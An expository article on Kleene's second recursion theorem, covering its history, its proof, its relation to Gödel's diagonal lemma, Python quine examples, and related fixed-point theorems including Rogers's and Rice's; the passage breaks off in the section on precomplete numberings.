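# Kleene's second recursion theorem: statement, proof and place in computability theory

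## Numbered programs and self-reference before 1938

Kleene's second recursion theorem is a basic result of computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which functions on the natural numbers 0, 1, 2, … a program can compute. The American logician Stephen Cole Kleene published it in 1938. It states that for every computable procedure that takes the code of a program and an ordinary input, there is a program that behaves exactly as the procedure does when given that program's own code and the same input. The theorem now has applications in most parts of logic and even in classical analysis. Moschovakis (2010), in *Kleene's Amazing Second Recursion Theorem*, discusses eighteen results in which it plays an important part.

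The theorem depends on numbering programs and formulas, so that either can become the input of another program or the subject of another formula. Kurt Gödel had done this for formulas in 1931. A few years later, Kleene found the same kind of self-application in a different formalism, the λ-calculus, and carried it over to numbered programs.

### Programs as numbers

A program might read a number x and try y = 0, 1, 2, … in turn until it finds a y with y × y = x, then return that y. On input 9 it returns 3, but on input 10 it searches forever and returns nothing. A function that some program computes, possibly with no value at some inputs, is a *partial computable function* (called "partial recursive" in older texts). It is *total* if it has a value at every input. The literature uses ≃ instead of = between expressions that may lack a value. The statement A ≃ B means that A and B are both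 undefined, or both defined and equal.

A program is a finite text, so it can be encoded as a number. Gödel's method replaces the symbols with numbers n₁, n₂, n₃, … and multiplies together 2 to the power n₁, 3 to the power n₂, 5 to the power n₃ and so on through the primes. Factorising the product recovers the text. A number e that encodes a program is an *index*, and φ_e is the partial computable function which that program computes. Every such function has many indices, so φ_a and φ_b may be the same function even when a and b are different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* (2020) points out that one can pad a program with steps that add a number and then subtract it again, which changes the code without changing any output.

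Once programs are numbers, a program can take another program as its input, as an interpreter does. The mathematical counterpart of an interpreter is the *universal function*, a partial computable function that takes e and x and returns φ_e(x). Kleene's normal form theorem of 1936 supplies the idea for building one. A number y can encode every step of a finished computation, and a mechanical check decides whether y records a halting run of program e on input x. The universal function tries y = 0, 1, 2, … until it finds such a record, then reads the output off the last step. If program e never halts on x, no such record exists and the search never ends, as it should, since φ_e(x) is undefined.

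It is also possible to write an input into a program's code. Let p be the index of this small program with two inputs:

> read a; read b; return a × b

Suppose the first input is to be 7 once and for all. A text editor could make the change:

> set a to 7; read b; return a × b

The new program has one input left and computes 7 × b. Nothing in this edit required any understanding of multiplication, and the same edit works on every program. That is the content of the *s-m-n theorem*: there is a total computable function s such that, for all p, y and x,

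φ_s(p,y)(x) ≃ φ_p(y,x).

The whole expression s(p,y) is the index on the left-hand side. (The odd name comes from Kleene's notation for the general case, in which one fixes m inputs and leaves n open.) The function s only rewrites the code of the program p and never runs it, so s(p,y) has a value even when p halts on no input. The input y may be any number, including p. In the example, s(p,p) encodes a program that multiplies its input by the number p. This program contains the code of the program it was made from, but not its own code. The 1938 proof shows how to construct a program that has access to its own code.

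This theory hardly depends on the choice of programming language. Kavvos (2017), in *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion*, treats a numbering of programs as a programming language and says that a reasonable one should at least express every partial computable function, have an interpreter for itself, and have a function s as above. A numbering with these properties is called *acceptable*. Hartley Rogers proved in 1958 that a computable one-to-one correspondence translates any acceptable numbering into any other, preserving the function that each program computes. Turing machines, systems of equations and modern programming languages, suitably coded, therefore all support the same theory. However, Kavvos also reports work on less well-behaved numberings in which the s-m-n theorem or Kleene's recursion theorem fails.

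### Why some values must be missing

It would be tidier to throw out the programs that run for ever and keep only total functions. An argument that goes back to Georg Cantor's work on infinite sets rules this out. Suppose that g₀, g₁, g₂, … is a list of total functions, and that one program computes g_i(x) from i and x. Define

g(x) = g_x(x) + 1.

This g is total and computable, but it differs from each g_i at the input i, so it is not on the list. Therefore no computable list of total functions contains all the total computable functions. The primitive recursive functions, for example, form such a list. They are the functions one can build from a few simple ones by composition and by the kind of step-by-step recursion that defines factorials. They are all total, and a program can list their definitions, so the diagonal function g for that list is computable but not primitive recursive.

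Now try the same trick on the list φ₀, φ₁, φ₂, … of all partial computable functions. The function

δ(x) ≃ φ_x(x) + 1

is partial computable, because the universal function computes φ_x(x) and adding 1 is easy. So δ has an index, say j, and is on the list after all. At its own index this gives

φ_j(j) ≃ φ_j(j) + 1.

No number equals itself plus one, so the equation can hold only if both sides are undefined. Program j on input j begins by calling the interpreter to compute the value of program j on input j. The interpreter starts a simulated copy, which begins with the same call, and this repeats forever. The computation never reaches the addition, so no contradiction arises.

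Assigning a value such as 0 wherever φ_x(x) is undefined does not repair the gap. The resulting function would be total and would differ from every φ_e at e, so no program computes it. Therefore no program can decide, for every x, whether φ_x(x) is defined. This is a form of the undecidability of the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved for his machines. A theory can have a universal function for all its functions only if it allows undefined values.

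### Gödel, Carnap and the diagonal lemma

Gödel's paper of 1931 applied diagonal reasoning to formulas in place of programs. Its aim was to show that formal systems of arithmetic are incomplete, meaning that they leave some sentences neither provable nor refutable. He gave each formula a code number and showed that such systems can express facts about the codes, among them the fact that a formula is provable. Later logicians isolated the general principle at work, which now bears the name *diagonal lemma*. Let T be a theory with enough arithmetic to reason about computable functions on codes; first-order Peano arithmetic will do. Write ⌜σ⌝ for the numeral of the code of σ. The lemma states that for every formula θ(v) with one free variable v there is a sentence σ such that

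T proves σ ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝).

The proof takes four lines.

1. Let d(n) be the code of the sentence that results from the formula with code n when the numeral for n replaces its variable.
2. Let χ(v) be the formula θ(d(v)), and let k be its code.
3. Let σ be the sentence χ(k), that is, θ(d(k)).
4. By the definition of d, the number d(k) is the code of χ(k), which is σ. T can verify this calculation, so T proves d(k) = ⌜σ⌝ and hence σ ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝).

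Line 2 assumes that the language of T has a symbol for d. If it has none, one can use a formula S(x, x, y) expressing that y is the result of the substitution, and let χ(v) be "there is a y such that θ(y) and S(v, v, y)". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Diagonalization Lemma* gives the proof in this form. This version also requires showing that T proves the result of the substitution is unique.

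Substitution in formulas closely resembles the s-m-n theorem, since replacing a variable by a numeral is the same sort of mechanical edit as writing an input into a program. The function d(n), which puts a formula's code into the formula itself, corresponds to s(p,p). Gaifman (2006), in *Naming and diagonalization, from Cantor to Gödel to Kleene*, explains the resemblance with a general theorem about domains in which some objects name functions on the same domain. Kleene's recursion theorem and the fixed-point theorem behind Gödel's proof are both special cases.

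Gödel needed only one choice of θ, namely "v is not the code of a provable formula". The resulting σ is equivalent to its own unprovability. If T is consistent, it does not prove σ, and under the somewhat stronger assumption of ω-consistency, it does not refute σ either. Rudolf Carnap's *Logische Syntax der Sprache* extended the construction to arbitrary θ in 1934, and Gödel noted the generalization in lectures at Princeton the same year. According to Smith's *Expounding the First Incompleteness Theorem*, Carnap proved that for every θ there is a σ that is *true* exactly when θ(⌜σ⌝) is true, but did not show that the theory *proves* the equivalence. Textbooks often credit him with the whole lemma, including the provability of the equivalence. He had everything needed to prove this stronger statement, and his result can fairly be called the first general version if it is understood as a result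 about truth.

Kleene read Gödel's 1931 paper closely as a student at Princeton, after John von Neumann spoke on it at the mathematics colloquium there. He and his fellow student J. Barkley Rosser also took the notes of Gödel's 1934 lectures. However, Kleene's own account of how he came to the recursion theorem does not start with Gödel's work.

### Circular definition in the λ-calculus

Kleene's teacher Alonzo Church devised the λ-calculus, a notation for functions in which every term is a variable, a function λx.P that takes x to P, or the application of one term to another. Computation consists of *reduction*, which replaces (λx.P)(N) with the result of substituting N for x in P.

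*Origins of Recursive Function Theory* (Kleene, 1981) uses an example from school algebra, in which (λx.x⁴ + 3x² + 2)(2) reduces to 2⁴ + 3 × 2² + 2, which is 30. The pure lambda calculus has no built-in numbers or powers, so Church represented a positive integer n by the term that applies a function n times. The numeral for 2 is λfx.f(f(x)).

For his doctoral thesis, Kleene tried to find terms for as many computable functions as he could think of, and at first almost every kind of definition needed its own device. Even the predecessor function, which takes n + 1 back to n, was a problem. The solution came to him in a dentist's office early in 1932. He started from the triple (1, 1, 1) and repeatedly turned a triple (a, b, c) into (b, c, c + 1), which produces (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (2, 3, 4), …. After n steps, the first member of the triple is the predecessor of n, if one counts 1 as its own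 predecessor. When Kleene brought him the result, Church had almost convinced himself that no such term existed.

Some time after finishing the thesis, and before 1 July 1935, Kleene found a method that covers recursive definitions in general. He called it "circular definition". For any term F and any number of arguments there is a term X such that

X(x₁, …, x_p) reduces to F(X, x₁, …, x_p).

One may define X by an instruction F that already mentions X. To get factorials, let F(X, n) be 1 if n = 1, and n × X(n − 1) otherwise. Then X(3) reduces to 3 × X(2), then to 3 × 2 × X(1), and finally to 6. The theorem does not guarantee that X(n) has a value. If F(X, n) is X(n) + 1, then X(n) reduces to X(n) + 1, then to X(n) + 1 + 1, and never to a numeral, just as φ_j(j) above never reached one. Kleene regarded this as a merit, because it separates the existence of a term for the function, which is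 guaranteed, from the question of which arguments give the function a value.

The proof is startlingly short. Terwijn (2024), in *Fixed Point Theorems in Computability Theory*, gives its pattern as follows. Let

W = λx.F(xx).

Applying W to itself puts W for x in F(xx), and so

WW = F(WW).

The term WW is the X that the theorem requires, since supplying the arguments x₁, …, x_p on both sides gives the displayed property. The proof relies on self-application, which the λ-calculus allows directly because any term can take any term, including itself, as its argument. In Terwijn's view, this is why the fixed point arises naturally there, while the proof for partial computable functions seems mysterious. A program that operates on numbers can take another program as its argument only through an index.

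Kleene used the theorem to rework his earlier results in a 1936 paper, treating primitive recursion and the search for the least number with a given property as applications of it. His version of the calculus admitted λx.P as a term only if x occurred in P, so he could not simply drop X in a case such as n = 1 above, where the definition does not need it. He therefore provided a further term H such that H(X) reduces to the numeral 1, which let him erase X.

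### From λ-terms to partial functions

When Church proposed that the λ-definable functions are all the functions for which algorithms exist, the claim now known as Church's thesis, Kleene "sat down to disprove it by diagonalizing out of the class". Diagonalization would have worked against any computable list of total functions. But he realised that one cannot carry out the diagonal step effectively for the λ-definable functions, and he became a supporter of the thesis overnight.

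After 1935 Kleene moved most of his work out of the λ-calculus. Audiences had received it coolly, and he thought that the general recursive functions, which Gödel had defined in 1934 by systems of equations, were closer to the language of ordinary mathematics. Gödel's definition covered only total functions. In work he did in 1936 and published in 1938, Kleene dropped the requirement that the equations yield a value for every argument, which led him to the partial recursive functions and the use of ≃ between them. He recalled that Church and Turing had deliberately avoided this generalisation. It allowed every natural number to stand for some partial function, as every closed λ-term had done from the start.

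Moschovakis, who was Kleene's student, relates that when some students asked Kleene how he had found the recursion theorem for these functions, he replied that he had just "fiddled around" with the s-m-n theorem. Moschovakis wonders whether the answer was facetious, and suggests that Kleene may have drawn on similar results in the λ-calculus. Kleene's 1981 memoir supports the suggestion, although he wrote it more than forty years after the event. He recalls needing the recursion theorem for his 1938 paper, which was about ordinals, the numbers that continue counting past the finite, and systems of natural numbers that serve as notations for them. He remembered that he had the theorem in the λ-calculus, and found a proof for partial recursive functions that was "less than one line long".

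## Kleene's theorem of 1938: statement, proof and a worked example

Kleene's paper *On notation for ordinal numbers* (1938) is six pages long, and the recursion theorem takes up two lines of it. Moschovakis remarks that Kleene stated the theorem "unbilled" at the end of the second section. On the next page, Kleene used it to prove a result about ordinals. He always called it simply the recursion theorem. In 1967, Rogers suggested adding "second" when Kleene's other recursion theorem, published in 1952, also comes up.

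### Statement and proof

Let f(e,x) be a partial computable function. Then there is an index e such that, for every x,

φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x).

One can think of f as specifying what to do with a program's code and an ordinary input. The theorem gives a program e that meets this specification for its own code. Since the first input of f is a code rather than a function, f may depend on how the program is written. Kleene explained in a footnote that he worked with code numbers because only they are directly available, and in general no effective method decides whether two of them define the same function.

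The proof first chooses p and then e.

1. The s-m-n function s is total and computable, and f is partial computable. Therefore f(s(y,y),x) is a partial computable function of y and x. Let p be an index for it, so that φ_p(y,x) ≃ f(s(y,y),x) for all y and x.
2. Let e = s(p,p). This number exists whatever f is, because s has a value at every pair of inputs.
3. By the definition of e, φ_e(x) is φ_s(p,p)(x).
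4. By the s-m-n theorem, φ_s(p,p)(x) ≃ φ_p(p,x).
5. By the choice of p, with p itself in the place of y, φ_p(p,x) ≃ f(s(p,p),x).
6. By the definition of e again, f(s(p,p),x) ≃ f(e,x).

Steps 3 to 6 together give φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x). If f(e,x) is undefined for some x, program e does not halt on that x.

The proof uses very little apart from the s-m-n theorem, as Kleene's remark about fiddling suggests. It needs an index for every partial computable function, and the function s. Jones (2013), in *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability*, points out that the proof does not use the universal function, although most applications do, because their f has to run the program whose code it receives. He also notes that e need not be the only index with the required property.

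### Why the code appears twice

The double use of y in s(y,y), which looks like a trick, picks out the diagonal of a table. In *Diagonalization and the Recursion Theorem*, Owings proves an abstract version of the theorem and explains it as a diagonal argument. For numbered programs, the table has rows and columns numbered 0, 1, 2, …. The entry in row q and column y is the one-input function that program q computes once its first input is fixed as y. This function has index s(q,y), so the functions on the diagonal have indices s(0,0), s(1,1), s(2,2) and so on.

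We now change the diagonal by replacing the function with index s(y,y) in column y with the function that takes x to f(s(y,y),x). The new sequence of functions is computable from y and x, so it is already a row of the table, and p is the number of that row. Row p crosses the diagonal in column p. The function there has index s(p,p) because it lies on the diagonal, and it takes x to f(s(p,p),x) because it lies in row p. Therefore e = s(p,p) is an index of the function that takes x to f(e,x), which proves the theorem.

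Cantor's argument changes every entry on the diagonal and concludes that the result is not on the list. In Kleene's proof, the result is always on the list, so the change must leave at least one diagonal entry the same. When f(e,x) ≃ φ_e(x) + 1, the unchanged entry is the function that is undefined on every input, because adding 1 changes any defined value.

It can still seem that e would need to contain a copy of e, which would contain another copy, and so on for ever. A finite text cannot contain a complete copy of itself together with anything else. But e contains only the text of p and a method for getting from p to s(p,p). Jones writes out the construction as an actual program. When e runs on an input x, it

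1. stores the text of p, which stands in e as a quoted constant;
2. applies the s-m-n edit to that text, with the same text as the input to be fixed, and so obtains s(p,p), which is e;
3. runs the program for f on e and x.

The text of p therefore appears twice in e, once as data and once as instructions. The second step is so simple that Jones can program it in a language with no tests or loops, where every program finishes in a fixed number of steps.

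### A program that returns its own code

The simplest interesting case is f(e,x) = e. The theorem gives an index e with φ_e(x) = e for every x. The program with this index returns its own code on every input, so it is a *quine*.

The following Python program carries out the proof for this f, using program texts instead of numbers. In Python, `lambda x: …` denotes the function that takes x to what follows the colon, and `repr(y)` is the text y in quotation marks.

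```python
def s(p, y):
    return "lambda x: (" + p + ")(" + repr(y) + ", x)"

p = 'lambda y, x: "lambda x: (" + y + ")(" + repr(y) + ", x)"'

e = s(p, p)

print(eval(e)(0) == e)
```

The function s takes the text of a two-input program and a value y, and returns the text of a one-input program in which y is already filled in. The text p is a program with inputs y and x. Its body is the definition of s written out with y in both places, so it computes s(y,y), which is f(s(y,y),x) for this f. The third definition is the second step of the proof. The last line turns the text e into a working function, runs it on 0 and compares the result with e. It prints `True`. The text e is a single line:

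```python
lambda x: (lambda y, x: "lambda x: (" + y + ")(" + repr(y) + ", x)")('lambda y, x: "lambda x: (" + y + ")(" + repr(y) + ", x)"', x)
```

The text of p is 56 characters long and e is 131. e consists of p, p again in quotation marks, and the 17 characters that s puts around them.

Other choices of f need a change only in p. For example, let f(e,x) be the length of e plus x:

```python
p = 'lambda y, x: len("lambda x: (" + y + ")(" + repr(y) + ", x)") + x'
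```

With the same s, the text s(p,p) is now 149 characters long, and the program returns 149 + x on input x.

Python's built-in operation for quoting text hides some of the work. Moss's *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs* uses a language, 1#, that has no such operation. Programs in 1# are strings of the symbols 1 and #, and they work on registers that hold strings of the same kind. The instructions can only add a symbol to a register, remove one and branch on what it was, or jump. Moss writes a program `diag` that turns any string x into a program that writes x and then runs x on it. For programs with no ordinary input, this is the step from x to s(x,x). If f(e) = e, then p only has to compute s(y,y), so `diag` can serve as p. Applying `diag` to itself gives the quine, which Moss calls `self`.

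The online lesson *Self-Replicating Programs* prints both programs in full. `diag` has 161 symbols and `self` has 557. The first 396 symbols of `self` write out `diag`, and the remaining 161 are `diag` itself. Starting from empty registers, `self` takes 14,204 steps to produce its own text.

A Turing machine may halt with stray marks on its tape next to the answer, so Moschovakis chooses a different f. Let tidy(e) be the code of a machine that computes the same answers as machine e but erases everything else before it halts. The theorem gives a z such that machine z, started on a blank tape, outputs tidy(z). Machine tidy(z) has the same output and leaves nothing else on the tape, so it prints exactly its own code.

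The construction works the same way when f does not use the code. If f(e,x) = x, then e computes the identity function, but it builds a copy of its own text before it returns x. Jones measured this preparation for Moss's version of the theorem in 1#. With a small program for f, it took between 20,000 and 40,000 steps, and a version closer to Kleene's proof was about half as fast. If f is instead the universal function, then f(e,x) ≃ φ_e(x). Every index e satisfies the resulting equation φ_e(x) ≃ φ_e(x), so the theorem does not restrict what e computes. The e constructed in the proof never halts, because it rebuilds its code and runs the copy, which does the same.

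### The version with parameters

Often f depends on a further number y, and one wants an index e for each y. The proof provides a way to compute it. For every partial computable f(e,y,x) there is a total computable function z such that, for all y and x,

φ_z(y)(x) ≃ f(z(y),y,x).

The proof is the same, with y as an extra parameter. The s-m-n theorem also lets us fix two inputs, with φ_s(p,u,y)(x) ≃ φ_p(u,y,x). The function f(s(u,u,y),y,x) of u, y and x is partial computable, so it has an index p. Let z(y) = s(p,p,y). Then φ_z(y)(x) ≃ φ_p(p,y,x) ≃ f(s(p,p,y),y,x) ≃ f(z(y),y,x).

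The parameter can be a code of f itself. The function that takes e, n and x to φ_n(e,x) is partial computable, this time because of the universal function. Applying the theorem to it gives a total computable h such that, for all n and x,

φ_h(n)(x) ≃ φ_n(h(n),x).

Kavvos calls this the constructive form of the theorem. If n is an index of f, then h(n) is the e whose existence the original theorem asserts. A single program computes this e from any index of f, and it always halts because it edits the code of f without running it. Terwijn uses the name "second recursion theorem" only for the version with parameters, which can confuse readers who know the name from other sources.

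Because the proof is mechanical, it also has practical uses. *Bootstrapping Mutual Attestation with Kleene's Second Recursion Theorem* (2026) bases a set of transpilers, which translate source code into other source code, on the proof of this version and on a proof that covers several programs at once.

Raymond Smullyan's double recursion theorem, which Moss also discusses, states that for any partial computable f(a,b,x) and g(a,b,x) there are indices a and b with φ_a(x) ≃ f(a,b,x) and φ_b(x) ≃ g(a,b,x). The version of Kleene's theorem with parameters gives a short proof. With b as the parameter, it yields a total computable z with φ_{z(b)}(x) ≃ f(z(b),b,x) for all b. Applying the original theorem to g(z(b),b,x) then gives an index b with φ_b(x) ≃ g(z(b),b,x), and setting a = z(b) completes the proof. For example, if f(a,b,x) = b and g(a,b,x) = a, each program returns the other's code.

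### Comparison with the diagonal lemma

The proof parallels that of the diagonal lemma. In both, we combine the given object with self-substitution, take the code of the result, and substitute that code into the result.

| Diagonal lemma | Kleene's theorem |
|---|---|
| A formula θ(v) | A partial computable function f(e,x) |
| d(n), the code of formula n with the numeral for n in place of its variable | s(n,n), the code of program n with n fixed as its first input |
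| χ(v), which is θ(d(v)), with code k | p, an index for f(s(y,y),x) |
| σ, which is χ(k), with code d(k) | e, which is s(p,p) |
| T proves σ ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝) | φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x) for every x |

The main difference is in the last line. The diagonal lemma gives an equivalence that the theory T proves, so T has to verify that d(k) is the code of σ. Kleene's theorem instead gives an equality between what a program does and what f prescribes. The program computes s(p,p) when it runs, so no theory has to prove anything about the program.

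Kleene's theorem is also slightly older than the diagonal lemma in its modern form. In a 1980 history of the lemma, Smorynski traces the first explicit general statement of the provable equivalence to Rosser in 1939, a year after Kleene's paper, though he says he had not searched the literature exhaustively.

### Incompleteness from Kleene's theorem

Given this parallel, it is natural to ask whether one can get Gödel's result from Kleene's theorem without proving the diagonal lemma first. Moschovakis shows that one can, by way of a weaker lemma. Let T be a theory in the language of arithmetic whose proofs a program can check. The derivation also needs a translation from halting to provability. This is a total computable function r such that, for every e,

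program e halts on input 0 if and only if r(e) is the code of a theorem of T.

If T proves only true sentences and has enough arithmetic to verify finished computations, then r(e) can be the code of the sentence "program e halts on input 0". Logicians call the set of theorems *complete* when every set that a program can list has such a translation.

Now let θ(v) be any formula, and let f(e,x) be the function that ignores x and first computes r(e). If r(e) is not the code of a sentence, f returns 0. Otherwise it searches the proofs of T for a proof of θ applied to the numeral for r(e), and returns 0 if it finds one. Kleene's theorem gives a program with code e that computes f(e,x) on every input x.

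The number r(e) must be the code of a sentence. If it were not, e would halt, and then r(e) would be the code of a theorem, which is a sentence after all. Call the sentence σ. By the choice of r, T proves σ if and only if program e halts on input 0. By the construction of e, program e halts on input 0 if and only if T proves θ(⌜σ⌝). Therefore

T proves σ if and only if T proves θ(⌜σ⌝).

This condition is weaker than the conclusion of the diagonal lemma. If T proves σ ↔ θ(⌜σ⌝), then a proof of either side yields a proof of the other, so the condition holds. But it also holds whenever T proves neither side, even if T cannot prove that the two are equivalent. Kleene's theorem is about what programs do, and r translates only halting into provability. The derivation therefore shows that T proves σ exactly when it proves θ(⌜σ⌝), but it does not give a proof in T that the two are equivalent.

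The weaker condition is enough for the first incompleteness theorem. Let θ(v) express "no number is the code of a proof in T of the sentence with code v", and suppose that T is consistent. If T proved σ, some number would code that proof, and T could prove this and so refute θ(⌜σ⌝). But by the condition T would also prove θ(⌜σ⌝), so T would be inconsistent. Therefore T does not prove σ and, by the condition again, does not prove θ(⌜σ⌝). Yet θ(⌜σ⌝) is true, since σ has no proof in T. If T proves only true sentences, it does not refute θ(⌜σ⌝) either, so θ(⌜σ⌝) is undecided in T.

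Moschovakis concludes that such a T does not refute σ itself, but this does not follow from the stated condition alone. Peano arithmetic refutes 0 = 1, yet that sentence also satisfies the condition, because Peano arithmetic does not prove 0 = 1 and, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, does not prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable. The safe choice of undecided sentence is therefore θ(⌜σ⌝), which is equivalent to σ in the usual proof.

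The existence of r is harder to establish for a consistent theory that may prove false sentences, since the theory might prove that a program halts when it does not. John Myhill showed in 1955 that the set of theorems is still complete for every consistent theory that extends Robinson's Q, a weak arithmetic, and whose proofs a program can check. Moschovakis's proof of this result uses Kleene's theorem again, in the version with parameters.

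## The first recursion theorem, Rogers's fixed-point theorem and later generalisations

Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952) contains a different theorem about recursive definitions, which he called the first recursion theorem. It is about operations on functions, and its statement does not mention codes. An operation F takes a partial function g and returns another partial function F(g). The usual definition of factorials, for instance, corresponds to the operation with

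F(g)(0) = 1 and F(g)(n + 1) ≃ (n + 1) × g(n).

A function g satisfies the definition exactly when F(g) = g, that is, when g is a *fixed point* of F.

### Recursion by iteration

An operation F is computable if a program can compute F(g)(x) by querying values of g. The program may make several queries in parallel, as long as the order in which they return does not affect the result. If g is undefined at some input, a query there never returns, and the program cannot distinguish it from a slow query.

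Say that q *extends* g if q(x) = g(x) wherever g(x) has a value. Every computable F then has two properties:

- It is monotone. If q extends g, then F(q) extends F(g), because the answers that led to a value of F(g) are also available from q.
- It is continuous. If F(g)(x) has a value, the program used only finitely many values of g to find it, so some finite part of g gives the same value.

The first recursion theorem states that every computable F has a least fixed point, and that this fixed point is a partial computable function. "Least" means that every other fixed point extends it.

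The proof starts from the function g₀ that has no values at all and applies F repeatedly, so that g₁ = F(g₀), g₂ = F(g₁) and so on. For factorials, the first steps are:

| | n = 0 | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g₀ | – | – | – | – |
| g₁ | 1 | – | – | – |
| g₂ | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| g₃ | 1 | 1 | 2 | – |

By monotonicity, each function in the sequence extends the one before. Let g be the union of these functions. If F(g)(x) = y, then F gives the same value at x when applied to some finite part of g. Some g_k contains that part, so F(g_k)(x) = y. But F(g_k) is the next function in the sequence, so g(x) = y. Conversely, if g(x) = y, then F(g_k)(x) = y for some k, and F(g)(x) = y by monotonicity. Therefore F(g) = g.

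Let q be any fixed point. It extends g₀, and if it extends g_k, then q = F(q) extends F(g_k). So q extends every function in the sequence, and hence g.

The last step is to compute g. A program for F(g_k) runs the program for F and, whenever that program needs a value of its input function, runs the program for g_k to get it. To find g(x), Kavvos runs the programs for g₀, g₁, g₂, … on x in parallel, adding one more at each stage, and returns the first value that appears. All the programs that halt on x give the same value, because each function extends the one before.

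Moschovakis reports that Kleene considered this theorem perhaps the strongest argument for Church's thesis, which is also called the Church–Turing thesis.

### When the definition can use the code

Kleene's 1938 theorem can also be used to compute factorials. Let f(e,0) = 1 and f(e,n + 1) ≃ (n + 1) × φ_e(n). The theorem gives a program e that computes n! on every input n. This f uses e only to run it, whereas in the earlier examples f returns the code or measures its length, so no operation on functions corresponds to f.

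A total computable function h on codes is *extensional* if φ_a = φ_b always implies φ_{h(a)} = φ_{h(b)}. Such an h defines an operation on the partial computable functions by F(φ_e) = φ_{h(e)}. John Myhill and John Shepherdson proved in 1955 that every such F is monotone and continuous, and extends to a computable operation on all partial functions. The first recursion theorem therefore applies to F, even though h has access to the codes.

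Moschovakis derives this result from Kleene's theorem of 1938. To show that F is monotone, suppose that φ_b extends φ_a and that φ_h(a)(x) = w. Kleene's theorem gives a program e that, on input y, runs program a on y while running program h(e) on x. If h(e) returns w, e also runs program b on y, and it returns the first value that a or b produces. If h(e) did not return w on x, then φ_e would equal φ_a, and since h is extensional, h(e) would return w on x, a contradiction. So h(e) returns w on x. It follows that φ_e = φ_b, and hence φ_h(b)(x) = w. The proof of continuity is similar.

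What Kleene's 1938 theorem does not promise is a least fixed point. When f is the universal function, every index is a solution. With an ordinary interpreter for f, the construction in the proof gives the least one, which has no values, but an example due to Rogers, which Kavvos works through, shows that it can give something else. In terms of f, the example runs as follows. Let k(n) be the index that the construction produces from an index n of f. Kleene's theorem gives a program m with

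φ_m(e,x) = 0 if e = k(m), and φ_m(e,x) ≃ φ_e(x) otherwise.

By the choice of k, φ_k(m)(x) ≃ φ_m(k(m),x) = 0 for every x, so the exceptional clause in m gives the correct answer for program k(m). Thus m is a correct interpreter for all programs, yet the construction applied to m yields the constant function 0. The fixed point therefore depends on the program chosen for f as well as on f itself.

Rogers also found a way to mechanically rewrite the program for any extensional h so that the construction does give the least fixed point. The rewritten program uses a finite set of values of φ_e only after it has found all of them by running e, so when e is the program's own code, each value depends on shorter computations. Van Emde Boas, in *Least fixed points and the recursion theorem*, gives an example of the counterintuitive behaviour that can result from defining the meaning of recursive procedures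 by the recursion theorem alone.

Moschovakis combines both of Kleene's theorems in one. Let Φ(e,x,g) be a computable operation that takes a code, an input and a partial function. Then there is a number z such that φ_z is the least g with

Φ(z,x,g) ≃ g(x) for all x.

This reduces to the 1938 theorem when Φ does not depend on g, and to the first recursion theorem when Φ does not depend on e. To prove the general theorem, fix e and iterate from the function that is undefined everywhere, which gives a least solution g^e. The function f(e,x) ≃ g^e(x) is partial computable, so Kleene's 1938 theorem gives a z with φ_z = g^z. For example, setting Φ(e,0,g) = e and Φ(e,n + 1,g) ≃ (n + 1) × g(n) produces a program z that returns z × n! on input n.

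### Rogers's fixed-point theorem

Rogers's textbook of 1967 popularised another form of Kleene's 1938 theorem. For every total computable function h there is an index e such that

φ_e = φ_h(e).

One can think of h as a transformation of programs. However it rewrites them, it leaves the behaviour of at least one program unchanged.

To derive this from Kleene's theorem, let f(e,x) ≃ φ_h(e)(x). This f is partial computable because we can compute h(e) and then use the universal function to run the program with index h(e) on x. Kleene's theorem gives an e with φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x) ≃ φ_h(e)(x).

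Conversely, Kleene's theorem follows from Rogers's using only the s-m-n theorem. Let p be an index of f, and let h(e) = s(p,e). Then φ_h(e)(x) ≃ f(e,x) for all e and x. Rogers's theorem gives an e with φ_e = φ_h(e), so φ_e(x) ≃ f(e,x). *How Much Partiality Is Needed for a Theory of Computability?* (2023) derives Kleene's version from the fixed-point version in the same way.

The equation φ_e = φ_h(e) means that programs e and h(e) compute the same function, even if e and h(e) are different numbers. Higuchi (2026), in *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, gives the example h(n) = n + 1. No number equals its successor, but for some e, programs e and e + 1 compute the same function. The theorem does not identify that function. Similarly, let c(e) be the code of a program that returns e on every input. Any quine q is a fixed point of c, because programs q and c(q) both return q, but c(q)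 is not a quine unless c(q) = q.

The names of these theorems vary between sources. Higuchi and Terwijn both call Rogers's form Kleene's recursion theorem. Terwijn adds that "first recursion theorem" now mostly means the version without parameters, and that Kleene used this name for the version with parameters. The claim about Kleene's usage conflicts with the accounts of Moschovakis and Kavvos, who identify Kleene's first recursion theorem as the 1952 result about operations on functions.

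### Rice's theorem and unusual numberings

Rogers's form gives a short proof of Rice's theorem, which states that no program can decide any non-trivial property of the functions that programs compute. Suppose that φ_a has the property and φ_b lacks it.

1. If a program could decide from e whether φ_e has the property, then the function h with h(e) = b when φ_e has it, and h(e) = a otherwise, would be total and computable.
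2. By Rogers's theorem, φ_e = φ_h(e) for some e.
3. If φ_e has the property, then φ_h(e) = φ_b lacks it, and if φ_e lacks it, then φ_h(e) = φ_a has it. Either way this contradicts step 2.

So no program can decide, for example, whether a given program returns 0 on every input. As Higuchi points out, the theorem does not apply to properties of a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain character.

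Kleene's and Rogers's forms are equivalent for acceptable numberings, but not for all numberings. Kavvos reports Riccardi's 1980 result that some numberings of the partial computable functions satisfy Rogers's theorem but not Kleene's. These numberings cannot have an s-m-n function, since the derivation above would then give Kleene's theorem. Kavvos regards all non-acceptable numberings as pathological from a programmer's point of view.

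Such numberings help to show what the theorem depends on. Case and Moelius (2011) look for properties of a numbering that complement Kleene's theorem. James Royer had shown that the ability to combine programs with if-then-else complements the constructive form of the theorem, in which a program finds e from f. Case and Moelius prove that neither if-then-else nor any other construct of the same extensional kind complements the weaker form, which guarantees only that e exists.

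### Precomplete numberings

Rogers's theorem can hold when numbers stand for things other than functions. In the theory Yuri Ershov developed, a numbering is any map γ from the natural numbers onto a set. Two numbers n and m are equivalent, written n ~ m, if γ(n) = γ(m). The numbering is *precomplete* if for every partial computable ψ there is a total computable t such that t(n) ~ ψ(n) whenever ψ(n) is defined.

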